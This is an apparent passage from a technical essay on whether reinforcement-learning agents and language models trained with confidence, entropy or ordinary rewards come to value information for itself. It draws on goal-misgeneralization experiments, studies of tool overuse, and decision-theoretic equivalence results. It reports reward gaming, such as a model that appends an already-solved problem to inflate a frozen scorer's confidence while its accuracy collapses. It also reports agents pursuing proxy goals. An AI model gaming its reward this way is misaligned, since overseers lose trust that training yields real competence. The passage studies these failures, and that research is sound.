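A wrong option chosen with probability 0.97 gets a reward of −0.97. Like self-certainty, this reward uses the model's internal probabilities, but it compares them with the correct answer.

The term "information gain" covers several formulas. In *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward measures how much of the true answer appears in the text that the agent retrieves. It depends on what the agent finds, regardless of how the model interprets it, so it is closer to an observation reward than to a belief reward. He et al. describe another method, RLP, in which the model reasons before predicting the next token of an existing text and gets a higher reward if the reasoning improves the prediction. They also describe R-Zero, in which one model writes problems for a second and gets the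 highest reward when the second is about 50% confident, so the first model's reward depends on another model's uncertainty.

An agent can receive a reward tied to the truth even when its search ends in failure. *CIGPO* (2026) reports total information gain for 3,972 attempts by a search agent. The average was 4.06 for attempts with correct answers, 2.10 for those with wrong answers, and 2.97 for those that broke the required format. The paper cautions that easier questions could explain the higher figure for correct answers.

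### Whether token probabilities are beliefs

Self-certainty and entropy rewards are belief rewards only if the distribution over the next token is a belief about the world. It comes close when the answer to a question is a single token, because the model's probabilities for the possible answers then have the same form as a belief over hidden states. These probabilities also carry information about the truth. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the average probability of an answer's tokens ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the confidence stated by their calibrated model. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that entropy tracked accuracy best over the last few tokens of a response, where the answer usually is.

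For most tokens, entropy is a poor measure of whether the model knows a fact. It can be high because the model knows the fact but is unsure how to phrase it, and low because the model is repeating itself, though it may know nothing. He and colleagues saw such repetitive text in entropy training. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) partly fixes this by sampling several responses, grouping them by meaning and minimizing the entropy over the groups. Different wordings of one answer then no longer count as uncertainty, although the groups still describe what the model would write.

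Another problem is that once a model has reasoned its way to a written conclusion, the tokens of its final answer are nearly certain, because they only have to match the preceding text. Damani and colleagues give this as the reason that answer probabilities, though they ranked answers well, differed from the chance of being right by 0.36 on average.

Reinforcement learning further widens the gap between token probability and belief, because it treats the token distribution as a policy. Suppose a language model has read one "sound" result from the machine's sensor and should therefore believe with probability 0.8 that the machine is sound. If it receives a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis, its best policy is to write "sound" every time. The token's probability then goes to 1, although the proper belief is still 0.8. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence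 is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for correctness, and Zhao and colleagues found that GRPO using correct answers also raised self-certainty. High confidence after training is therefore poor evidence that the training rewarded confidence.

Models can also give correct answers that their written reasoning does not justify. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models whose training reward quickly reached its maximum, and describes them as memorizing rather than learning. A model may assign high probability to such an answer without having worked it out.

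The token distribution is thus closest to a belief when a model gives short factual answers without written reasoning, before reinforcement learning. The methods above mostly apply the reward to long responses during reinforcement learning, where negative token entropy rewards a model for making its own next action predictable. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote instead rewarded varied actions. For most tokens, the negative-entropy reward, like theirs, is not a function of a belief about the world.

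### What the model learns to want

A confidence reward makes some responses more likely, but the trained model need not represent its own confidence or choose a response because of it. Short answers, repeated phrases and the same answer to every problem each score well under at least one of these rewards, and a model can learn any of them as a habit.

Some of the gains clearly don't require a new goal. Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy by adjusting a model's token probabilities at each step as it generated text, and this improved its results on difficult science and coding problems. The method changes none of the model's parameters, so it could not have given the model a new goal. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) attributes its gains to reorganizing the model's existing knowledge. These results explain the early improvement in accuracy without a confidence goal, but they don't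 rule one out after longer training.

Zhao and colleagues normally reward a model for its own self-certainty, which the model calculates during training, so the measure changes as the model does. In one experiment, a frozen copy of the original model scored every response instead. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the frozen copy's average confidence, but responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. A desire for certainty about the original question would not explain the addition, because it did nothing to settle that question. But the frozen copy's scores rewarded the addition throughout, so the experiment shows what the reward encouraged but not what the model would have pursued without it.

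Evidence from unrewarded tasks is also limited. After training on mathematics, Zhao and colleagues' model did better on code, and often reasoned in ordinary language before writing it. Damani and colleagues tested their calibrated model on six datasets it had not trained on. Its stated confidence was off by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model. Both studies show that learned behavior can carry over to unrewarded tasks, but they can't show that either model valued certainty, because neither study gave its model a choice between becoming more certain and getting something else.

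A direct test would be to stop the reward, put the trained model in a new setting and check whether it still gives something up to become more certain. None of the studies discussed here did this, whether they trained language models for confidence or agents on curiosity bonuses. An analyst using Bayesian inverse planning who knows that a model had confidence training therefore has reason to include a certainty goal among the candidates and perhaps to raise its prior probability. How far to raise it is a matter of judgment, since no experiment has measured how often such training produces such a goal.

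## Whether agents trained on ordinary rewards come to value information for itself

Most reinforcement learning pays for something other than confidence or information gain: a correct answer, a finished task or points in a game. An agent trained this way might still come to value information for itself, because it has so often needed information to earn its reward. The argument has four steps:

1. When part of the world is hidden, an agent usually has to find something out before it can earn its reward.
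2. Training responds only to what an agent does. It cannot favor an agent that wants only the outcome over one that also wants to know, as long as the two behave alike.
3. Training may therefore produce an agent that also wants to know.
4. In a new setting, where information has a price and no use, that agent will still gather it.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) gives a typical example of gathering information before collecting reward. When an agent gets two attempts at a navigation task and cannot see everything, the best plan is usually to use the first attempt to look around and find the target, then go straight there on the second.

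### An appetite too small for training to notice

Suppose the agent has to diagnose the machine instead of repairing it. It earns 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and each test still subtracts 0.05. Its best plan is to test until one kind of reading outnumbers the other by a fixed amount.

| Lead at which the agent stops | Correct diagnoses | Average number of tests | Reward after penalties | Final certainty, 1 − H(b) |
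|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.94 | 0.794 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.85 | 0.742 | 0.885 |

An agent that wants only to be right stops at a lead of two. If a second agent also values its final certainty, with a weight below about 0.25, it stops at a lead of two as well, so the two agents have identical training records.

The two agents can behave differently when there is a machine to test but nobody wants a diagnosis. The first agent does nothing. If w is 0.2, the second agent runs one test, because 0.2 × 0.278 is about 0.056, slightly more than the penalty. Training could include such episodes, but if they made up one in a hundred, the useless tests would lower the second agent's average reward by only 0.0005.

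This calculation shows that training could preserve an existing appetite for information. The argument is weakest on whether training would create one, which the calculation doesn't show. The reward doesn't favor a w of 0.2 over 0, so the result depends on which goals a network learns most easily. The network might learn neither goal and just run tests whenever it has a machine and a sensor. Like an agent that values certainty, an agent with that habit would test even when nobody wants a diagnosis. But it would probably continue to a lead of two, as it did in training, while the agent that values certainty would stop after one test.

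### Keys and chests

The best-known experiment on whether agents come to value a means for itself used keys rather than information as the means. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in mazes containing keys and locked chests. An agent picks up any key it touches, opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 mazes, the researchers moved the agents to mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

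The agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The paper reports a much lower average reward in the new mazes, but not how often the agents collected surplus keys.

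Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it was correlated with the reward in training and is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. Collecting keys gave more frequent feedback than opening chests. But the agents may not have valued keys. A commenter on an earlier post about the experiment, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), suggested that the agents had learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Agents that followed this order would waste time in the new mazes even if keys had not become a goal.

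Information also gives frequent feedback, since almost every test makes the agent a little more certain. But an agent that wants certainty has to keep track of its own uncertainty, while an agent that wants keys only has to recognize an object on the screen. The agents in the maze had no memory, so they could not carry a belief from one step to the next. If networks favor simple goals, they should learn the goal of running the test more readily than the goal of being certain.

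In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much contrary experience it takes to prevent the problem. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but some had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents still overvalued keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys. In a simpler task, where a mouse had to learn to go to a piece of cheese rather than the dish the cheese usually sat on, 1% contrary experience was enough.

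They also proved more generally that training can leave a wrong goal uncorrected. Training never finds a perfect policy, so any standard for success must allow some shortfall in reward. If the share of situations that separate two goals is no larger than that shortfall, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can meet the standard. By design, the theorem does not cover which goals a network tends to learn, so it proves that the wrong goal is possible but not that it is likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the problem by training more often on mazes where the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible score. The equivalent for information would be to train more on episodes in which looking is a waste.

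### Agents that search too much

Search agents are closer to the argument because they collect information. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a language model to answer questions with a search engine and rewarded it only for its answers. By step 50, it was searching at least once on nearly every question, including questions it could have answered from memory. The share of its searches that came after it had found enough evidence rose throughout training, to about 50%. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in finished models. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini make more searches, its accuracy stopped improving at about seven, but its costs kept rising up to the highest limit they tried, 19.

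An agent can behave like this without valuing information for itself. If reward depends only on the answer, the agent loses nothing by searching. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) includes a proof that a Bayesian agent expects to gain from information, and points out that buyers who can inspect goods for free will want to inspect more and more. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, apply similar reasoning to language models that call tools. When calls carry no penalty, a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only 1 in 10,000.

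Zeng and colleagues tested this on models that use a Python interpreter to solve math problems. Training for correct answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool use from 2.2 rounds of calls per problem to 6.8. The researchers then continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call. Since a correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one received -1, a call now had to raise the chance of a correct answer by roughly 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. On three benchmarks, the average fell from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, while accuracy fell by only about one point. The lack of a penalty in the earlier training therefore explains much of the excess. But retraining with the penalty could remove a desire for information as easily as a habit of making calls, so the experiment doesn't show why the model made the extra calls.

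Their other explanation is that models underrate what they know. To see how reliably each model knew the answers, they had it answer every question 1,024 times without tools. One model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it almost always got right without help, but often made none on questions it got right less than 20% of the time. A model that wanted certainty should call tools most when it is least sure, and the models' answers did vary more on questions they knew less well. The models did not call tools more on those questions, which is evidence against a certainty goal, unless they are also badly wrong about how sure they should be.

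Some of the excess tool use looks like habit. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model called tools even for trivial questions after reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that such models come to call tools by default. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents learn to call a tool in response to superficial features of a prompt that happened to accompany high reward in training. These features don't change what the agent knows or could find out, so a desire to know doesn't explain why they trigger a call. Agents formed these associations only for tools they had already learned to use reliably.

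Searching can also be sensible when an agent can't tell in advance whether it will help. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which could not be answered (for example, who won the 2030 World Cup). Across the models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Searching was a reasonable bet overall, even though it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models recognized from 54.7% to 47.7%.

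When Tang, Yang and colleagues tried to reduce excess searches by applying a fixed penalty to every search, the model stopped making searches it needed, and its training collapsed at around step 250. They had more success penalizing only searches that the model could do without, judging by its other attempts at the same question. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy, compared with 1.25 searches and 42.9% for an earlier method, Search-R1.

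### Agents that ask and recheck

A model that values information for its own sake should ask many questions when asking carries no penalty. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. A simulated operator knew facts missing from the records, but would reveal one only if the model asked about a specific object. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affected the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline did not.

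The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the matching facts that didn't. Poor judgment about which facts matter explains these results better than valuing information for itself does, because the models didn't ask many questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, which asked the most, averaged 8.2 questions per task, and its first plan was unworkable in 58% of the tasks. The fourth model averaged 0.6 questions.

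Reasoning models also check their own answers more than seems useful. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that in eight models, most reflection after a first answer just confirmed that answer. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checking led DeepSeek-R1 to correct only five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that checks in the middle of a model's reasoning also rarely find errors.

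These low success rates don't rule out a certainty goal, since an agent that wants to be sure could value a check that only confirms its answer. Better evidence against such a goal comes from *First Try Matters*, which found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. An agent seeking certainty should check most where it has most doubt. Habit explains the pattern better, although a model may also reach its first answer to a hard problem too late to have much room left for checking.

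### People and monkeys

People and other animals seem to value some beliefs directly. Economists have often assumed, following George Stigler, that information is valuable only for improving decisions. Molnar and Loewenstein's *Thoughts and Players* describes an alternative called belief-based utility, the pleasure or pain of holding a belief, whether or not it is accurate. In an early model by Kreps and Porteus, people can care about when they learn something even if they cannot act on it. In another, by Akerlof and Dickens, workers in a dangerous industry avoid the unpleasant feeling of fear by choosing to believe that accidents are unlikely, and then take too few precautions.

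The workers want to believe that they are safe, and they may avoid evidence that they are not. Their reward is for a particular belief rather than for certainty, so an analyst who borrows from this literature should consider rewards of this kind as well as rewards like 1 − H(b).

Experiments with monkeys separate information from its usefulness more cleanly. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes one in which macaques chose among three colored targets by looking at them, then saw a cue and received a large or small amount of water. After one target, the cue always revealed how much water was coming. After another it did so half the time, and after the third it never did. The monkeys could not use the information to get more water, but they strongly preferred targets that gave it more often.

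The monkeys may not have been seeking certainty. The paper describing the experiment offers a model based on savouring, in which advance news of a large reward is valuable because the animal can enjoy looking forward to it. Habit is another possible explanation. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, monkeys searched for a cue they did not need to find, and the timing of their licking suggests that they knew this. They remained interested in the cue even when they already knew from an earlier one what to expect, which could be due to conditioned reinforcement, where a cue becomes attractive through its association with reward. But uncertainty also seems to matter, since *A neural network for information seeking* found that monkeys look toward objects with uncertain outcomes just before they learn the outcome.

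Valuing beliefs doesn't necessarily make people collect too much information. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), people paid for signals about job candidates before evaluating them. A Bayesian would always have bought at least three signals, but participants bought fewer than three in 54% of cases. In about half of cases, they stopped when another signal had an expected value of more than 50 cents.

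How relevant this is to artificial agents depends on where such preferences come from. Molnar and Loewenstein suggest that evolution made people enjoy believing that others respect them because this enjoyment motivates them to earn respect. If so, selection for survival and reproduction produced creatures that also care about their beliefs, much as training for one reward might produce an agent with another goal. But evolution, unlike training on one narrow task, worked over many generations and in varied surroundings, where a fact with no obvious use might matter later. The monkeys may also have inherited their preference, whereas the argument about artificial agents depends on their learning it from rewards. The comparison is more relevant to agents trained on many kinds of tasks, but an analyst can't use it to estimate how often training will have the same result.

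### Why an ordinary goal may be enough

The main objection to the argument is that looking usually takes time during training. With a discount factor of 0.95, each step of delay reduces the value of later reward by 5%, so training works against any desire for information strong enough to change what the agent does.

In the diagnosis task, a weight of more than 0.25 on certainty makes the agent test too much, and its reward falls from 0.794 to 0.742 or lower. A weight below 0.18 is too small to justify one useless test at the same penalty. Only weights between 0.18 and 0.25 would leave the agent's training behavior unchanged and produce a useless test afterward. If the penalty for a test later fell to 0.01, weights down to about 0.04 would also produce a useless test.

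This protection disappears when testing carries no penalty in training. An agent that wants only to be right then has a reason to test as often as it can, so training sets no upper limit on the weight. This is the case for language models that receive reward only for their answers. Such training is the most likely to leave in place a desire for information for its own sake, but it also gives the models an ordinary reason to test often.

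A second objection is that an agent with a goal about the world already has a reason to seek information if it plans well. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) showed that exploration can develop without a reward for it. They trained a small language model to choose among three slot machines whose odds stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, and rewarded it only for payouts. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70, while Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, scored 0.61. With a memory too short to hold enough earlier results, the model scored −0.05.

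When the odds changed after every episode, the trained agent scored 0.04. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when the agent cannot use what it learns, which would be strong evidence that it doesn't value information for itself. But the low score doesn't show that the agent had stopped exploring, because they measured exploration by reward, and exploring could not have raised the reward in this condition. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, also scored about zero.

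The objection also assumes that the agent can plan far enough ahead to see how the information will be useful. When it can't, a bonus for information may help it earn more of its ordinary reward, as in Cooper and Velasquez's search for a hidden target. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who observed that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they pursue a substitute. Training could then favor a goal of gaining information, rather than just fail to remove it. A network could get the same benefit by learning when to look, without having information as a goal. Even so, we should assign a certainty goal a higher prior probability in a short-sighted agent whose information took many steps to lead to reward than in a capable planner that gave up reward for every observation.

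## When a belief reward and an ordinary reward predict the same behavior

Before testing whether an agent has a goal about its own certainty, an analyst should check whether the agent's behavior could be evidence for or against that goal. Some belief rewards lead an agent that plans perfectly to make exactly the same choices as an ordinary reward would, so watching the agent for longer doesn't reveal which one it has. But each equivalence holds only under certain conditions, and a test can distinguish the two rewards by breaking one of those conditions.

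### Guessing the hidden state

Suppose the machine is behind glass again, so the agent can only test it or do nothing. One agent's reward at every step is the probability it assigns to the more likely condition, which is 0.5 before a test and 0.8 after one. Another agent has no belief reward, but at every step it also names a condition and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Its best strategy is to name the more likely condition, so its expected reward per step is also 0.5 before a test and 0.8 after one. Any testing plan gives both agents the same expected total reward, so they run the same tests.

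Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, prove this for every belief reward that is the highest of a finite set of linear functions:

ρ(b) = max over g of Σₛ b(s) R(s, g)

Each linear function becomes a prediction action g, and R(s, g) becomes the reward for making prediction g when the state is s. The conversion also works in reverse, from predictions to a belief reward, as long as the agent always makes the best prediction for its belief. Both conversions preserve the value of the agent's policy. Satsangi and colleagues studied which cameras a surveillance system should switch on, a choice that doesn't affect the people on camera, but their proof also covers actions that change the state. They say it extends easily to agents that also have ordinary goals.

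The agent's predictions must not change the world or give the agent information. A standard POMDP meets the second requirement because the agent doesn't observe its reward. Some trained agents do observe their reward, such as the slot-machine player of Rentschler and Roberts. If the agent that guesses the machine's condition could see its reward, it would guess while its belief was still fifty-fifty, see whether it had earned 1, and learn the condition without giving up 0.05 of reward for a test.

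The agent's beliefs must also be accurate, because the agent can assign a high probability to a guess whatever the machine's actual condition. An agent that covers the sensor, forgets doing so and becomes almost sure that the machine is sound will still guess wrong half the time. The timing of the rewards must match too. The diagnosis task in the previous section rewards one guess at the end, so the matching belief reward is the agent's top probability, given once rather than at every step.

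Negative entropy is a smooth curve, so no finite set of predictions reproduces it exactly. In a two-state example, Satsangi and colleagues replace the curve with two straight lines that touch it at 0.3 and 0.7. The agent loses about 0.35 for a right guess and about 1.2 for a wrong one. Because there are only two guesses and both have the same payoffs, this reward is the top-probability reward on a different scale. So a designer who specifies entropy and then approximates it this coarsely gets an agent that has a different goal and may stop testing sooner.

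### The decision behind a measure of uncertainty

More lines, and so more predictions, bring the approximation closer to entropy, and a separate prediction for every possible belief makes it exact. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give the general result. They define the cost of uncertainty in a decision problem as how much less the decision-maker expects to earn than if it could learn the state before choosing:

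C(b) = Σₛ b(s) maxₐ u(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the payoff from action a in state s. A measure of uncertainty is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem if and only if it is concave in the belief and equals zero whenever one state is certain. Frankel and Kamenica describe this theorem as basically a restatement of a well-known result. It is still the broadest of the equivalences, because an analyst can find a decision problem that gives entropy, or any other measure of this kind, a practical use.

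They also show how to construct the decision problem. The agent reports a probability for each state and is scored by a rule that makes an honest report the best one. For entropy, the payoff is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave the true state. For the quadratic measure, Σ b(s)(1 − b(s)), the agent loses the squared distance between its report and the truth, which is the Brier score summed over the states. If the agent believes the machine is sound with probability 0.8 and reports that, it loses 0.08 when the machine is sound and 1.28 when it is faulty. Its expected loss is 0.32, the value of the quadratic measure at 0.8.

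To match an entropy reward exactly, an environment must impose an infinite loss on an agent that assigns zero probability to the true state. Frankel and Kamenica note that no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty. An environment with bounded rewards can therefore only approximate an entropy reward. The two rewards' slopes with respect to the agent's belief differ most near certainty, where the slope of entropy becomes infinite.

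The decision can be something other than reporting probabilities. For example, entropy also arises when someone chooses a code to keep messages about the state short on average. Frankel and Kamenica show that, with two states, any measure covered by the theorem can come from a mixture of choices between two actions.

Suppose someone will offer the machine agent a ticket that pays 1 if the machine is sound, at a price drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the agent's belief in "sound" is q, it buys whenever the price is below q, so its expected gain before it hears the price is q²/2. This agent has an ordinary reward, but it values tests in the same proportions as an agent with the quadratic measure, because even a small change in its belief could change whether it buys at some price. Matching an agent with the entropy measure would require so much weight on prices near 0 and 1 that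 the weights would no longer form a probability distribution. An agent that expects to use a fact in many different ways can therefore behave just like one that values certainty.

| Belief reward | Decision problem that matches it | Before the test | Average after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest state | Name the state and earn 1 if right | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Minus the quadratic measure | Report probabilities and lose the squared distance from the truth | −0.5 | −0.32 |
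| Negative entropy, −H(b) | Report probabilities and earn log₂ of the one given to the true state | −1 | −0.722 |
| Half the square of b(sound) | Buy or refuse a ticket on "sound" at a random price | 0.125 | 0.17 |

Some belief rewards don't match any decision problem. For example, the museum guard who earns 1 whenever the top probability is above 0.8 will sometimes refuse a free test. An agent with an ordinary reward and accurate beliefs never has a reason to refuse one, because it can always ignore the result.

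Frankel and Kamenica also rule out rewards for the distance a belief moves. Suppose that at each reading, an agent earns the size of the change in its probability of "sound". If it reads two test results one at a time, it expects to earn 0.3 from the first and 0.19 from the second. If it reads both together, it expects only 0.3, because it earns nothing when the results cancel out. It would therefore prefer to read them separately. A decision-maker who acts only after seeing both results would not care, since the final belief is the same.

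Adding options to a decision can make previously useful information worthless. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves that a change to a decision problem makes information more valuable, for every starting belief and every information source, exactly when the new value function minus the old one is convex. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, a doctor can put a cast on an injured hand or do nothing. Adding the option to operate makes information at least as valuable as before, but adding the option to prescribe exercises, a compromise that suits an uncertain doctor, can make a small amount of information worthless.

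The machine agent could also have a compromise option. Suppose it could decline to make a diagnosis and receive a sure 0.85. When its belief was fifty-fifty, one test used to raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8, but now the agent would decline regardless of the test result. A prediction action avoids this problem because the agent makes its prediction in addition to its other actions.

### What choices of information cannot show

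Whitmeyer's theorem, applied in both directions, implies that two agents place the same value on every source of information exactly when their value functions differ by a linear function of the belief. Eliaz and Spiegler (2004), in *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?*, had already studied people who care directly about their beliefs, update by Bayes' rule, and can influence their beliefs only by choosing what to find out. They showed that adding any linear function of the belief to such a person's utility leaves all of those choices unchanged. This is because a Bayesian's expected future belief equals the present belief, so information cannot change the expected value of a linear term.

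Suppose one machine agent earns b(sound)² and another earns b(faulty)². The first would like to believe that the machine is sound, and the second that it is faulty. The two rewards differ by 2b(sound) − 1, which is linear in b(sound), so testing doesn't change the expected difference. At fifty-fifty, both agents expect 0.25 without a test and 0.34 with one, and any other test would also change both expected rewards equally. While the machine is behind glass and the agents can only test it, we can't tell from their tests which condition either agent hopes for. If the glass is removed and they can alter the machine, the first agent repairs it and the second breaks it.

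Eliaz and Spiegler also show that their utility function can include whatever a person gains by acting on a belief later. A person who values information only for its uses is therefore a special case of their model. An analyst who sees only which sources an agent consults can't tell how much of the agent's interest comes from later use and how much from caring about the belief itself.

However, the model cannot explain some choices about information. Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a patient who wants an accurate medical test when fairly sure of being healthy and avoids it when fairly sure of being ill. They prove that if the patient updates by Bayes' rule, no continuous utility over beliefs produces this pattern, even one that rewards believing in good health.

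With two states, the proof starts by subtracting a linear function from the utility so that certainty of either state is worth zero. This changes none of the patient's choices, and it makes full information worth zero from any starting belief. Suppose full information is at least as good as any other signal when the patient is nearly certain of one state, such as being healthy. For any less confident belief x, there is a signal that either proves the patient healthy or moves the belief to x. Its value is the utility of x times the chance of reaching x. Since full information is at least as good, the utility of x cannot be above zero. This holds for every x, so full information must also be best for a patient who expects to be ill.

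The same reasoning rules out a manager who seeks advice only when already fairly sure what it will be. Another of their proofs rules out a left-leaning reader who, however slight the bias, prefers a left-leaning newspaper to an objective one and an objective one to a right-leaning one. The left-leaning paper delivers welcome news more often, but a Bayesian reader finds that news less convincing.

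The model could explain why some people avoid information by giving them a concave utility. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a study in which 46% of people who had given blood for a genetic test declined to learn the results. The model has trouble explaining why the same person's attitude toward full information would reverse with their starting belief. This result applies to free information. If each test carries a penalty, an agent may stop testing near certainty because the little it could still learn isn't worth the penalty.

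If an analyst sees such a reversal when information is free, a fixed reward on beliefs plus Bayesian updating is the wrong explanation. Eliaz and Spiegler consider replacing expected utility, or letting utility depend on the earlier belief as well as the later one. They argue that the second change is too permissive because it would fit almost any choice. They prefer to drop Bayesian updating, and give the example of someone who treats every signal as completely reliable. Trained agents don't necessarily update by Bayes' rule either, so a strange attitude toward information may come from how an agent forms its beliefs rather than from what it wants.

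### Bonuses that cancel out

So far the equivalences have concerned rewards that look different but give beliefs the same value. A bonus for becoming more certain can also be present in the reward and have no effect on the best policy. In reward shaping, designers add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this is harmless if the added reward has the form

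F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Each step adds the potential of the new state, and the next step subtracts it again. Over an endless run with a discount factor below 1 and a bounded potential, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues extended shaping to agents that plan with beliefs. The potential can be any function of the belief. If it is the belief's negative entropy, the added reward is H(b) − γH(b′), which looks like a reward for information. Adding it to an ordinary reward does not change the agent's best policy.

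A potential can depend on beliefs without rewarding certainty. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses shaping for an agent that is unsure how much of its task it has completed. The potential is the average over the possible stages, so it is linear in the belief and favors progress rather than certainty.

Information gain differs only slightly from the shaping reward:

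H(b) − H(b′) = [H(b) − γH(b′)] − (1 − γ)H(b′)

The bracketed term is pure shaping, and the remaining term rewards certainty with the weight of 1 − γ found earlier. In an endless discounted run with no penalties or other rewards, that weight doesn't affect which policies are best, so information gain and negative entropy have the same best policies.

The equivalence can fail if the run ends. After T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to H(b₀) − γᵀH(b_T), and the last term depends on how certain the agent is at the end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must therefore be zero in every terminal state. For a potential based on entropy, this means treating the agent as certain once the run is over, whatever it believes. An agent that never looked then gets the same total shaping reward as one that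 looked carefully.

The difference is easy to see if the machine agent can leave at any time and earns nothing afterward. If it earns −H(b) at each step, it leaves immediately, because every uncertain step gives it a negative reward. If it earns 1 − H(b), it stays, runs some tests and keeps collecting reward. If it earns information gain, it tests until another test would gain too little, and is then indifferent between staying and leaving. The constant 1 determines whether the agent stays here, although it has no effect in an endless run.

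The cancellation also fails if the hidden state can change and the designer measures gain from the agent's predicted belief just before each observation. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of switching condition at each step, and the agent's belief in "sound" is 0.941. Before the next reading, that belief falls to 0.853 and its entropy rises from 0.32 to 0.60 bits. Gain measured from the earlier belief of 0.941 subtracts this rise, but gain measured from the predicted belief of 0.853 leaves it out. The rise was also left out for the agents that watched monsters instead of shooting them.

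### Shaping in agents that learn

All of this assumes perfect planning. Eck and colleagues introduced shaping on beliefs to improve the behavior of planners with short horizons. If an agent looks only a few steps ahead, the potential at the last step it considers doesn't cancel, so a shaping bonus for certainty can lead it to gather more information. A trained agent rarely has the best policy, so two rewards with the same best policy can still produce different behavior in it.

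In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) study agents that must learn the rules of their environment. They model this as what they call a Bayes-adaptive problem, where the state includes everything the agent has seen so far. Kim, Lim and colleagues had already proposed shaping for a method of this kind in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. Lidayan and colleagues point out that nobody had proved that Ng's theorem still holds in this setting, where the proof is harder because the rewards are also evidence about the environment.

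They prove that a bonus leaves the best way of learning unchanged in every such problem if and only if it has the potential-based form. The "only if" half is more useful to an analyst, because it means that any belief reward that doesn't reduce to shaping will change the best policy in some environment. The analyst can't tell from the theorem whether the agent's own environment is one of those.

Lidayan and colleagues also trained a neural network to play a game with two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The network had ten pulls to find the better one. The researchers added a bonus based on how often the network pulled whichever machine had paid out first. When they used the bonus as a shaping potential, the network learned faster and still reached the best strategy. When they used it as a direct reward, the network learned to stay with the first machine that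 paid, even when that was the worse one. Knowing that training included a bonus for X is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will do, because the result depends on whether the bonus cancels.

The guarantee is weaker in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns over many episodes. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus eventually becomes harmless if its potential has an upper limit and never falls as training continues. Negative entropy can fail this condition, although they name information gain as a natural example. It rises only on average, because a single surprising observation can make an agent less certain, as the second flip of the possibly biased coin did. The number of different actions the agent has tried so far does meet the condition.

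They also object to setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode, which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes as a way to remove the leftover term. What an agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next, so a potential that measures knowledge should not drop to zero between episodes.

### Whether information is always a means

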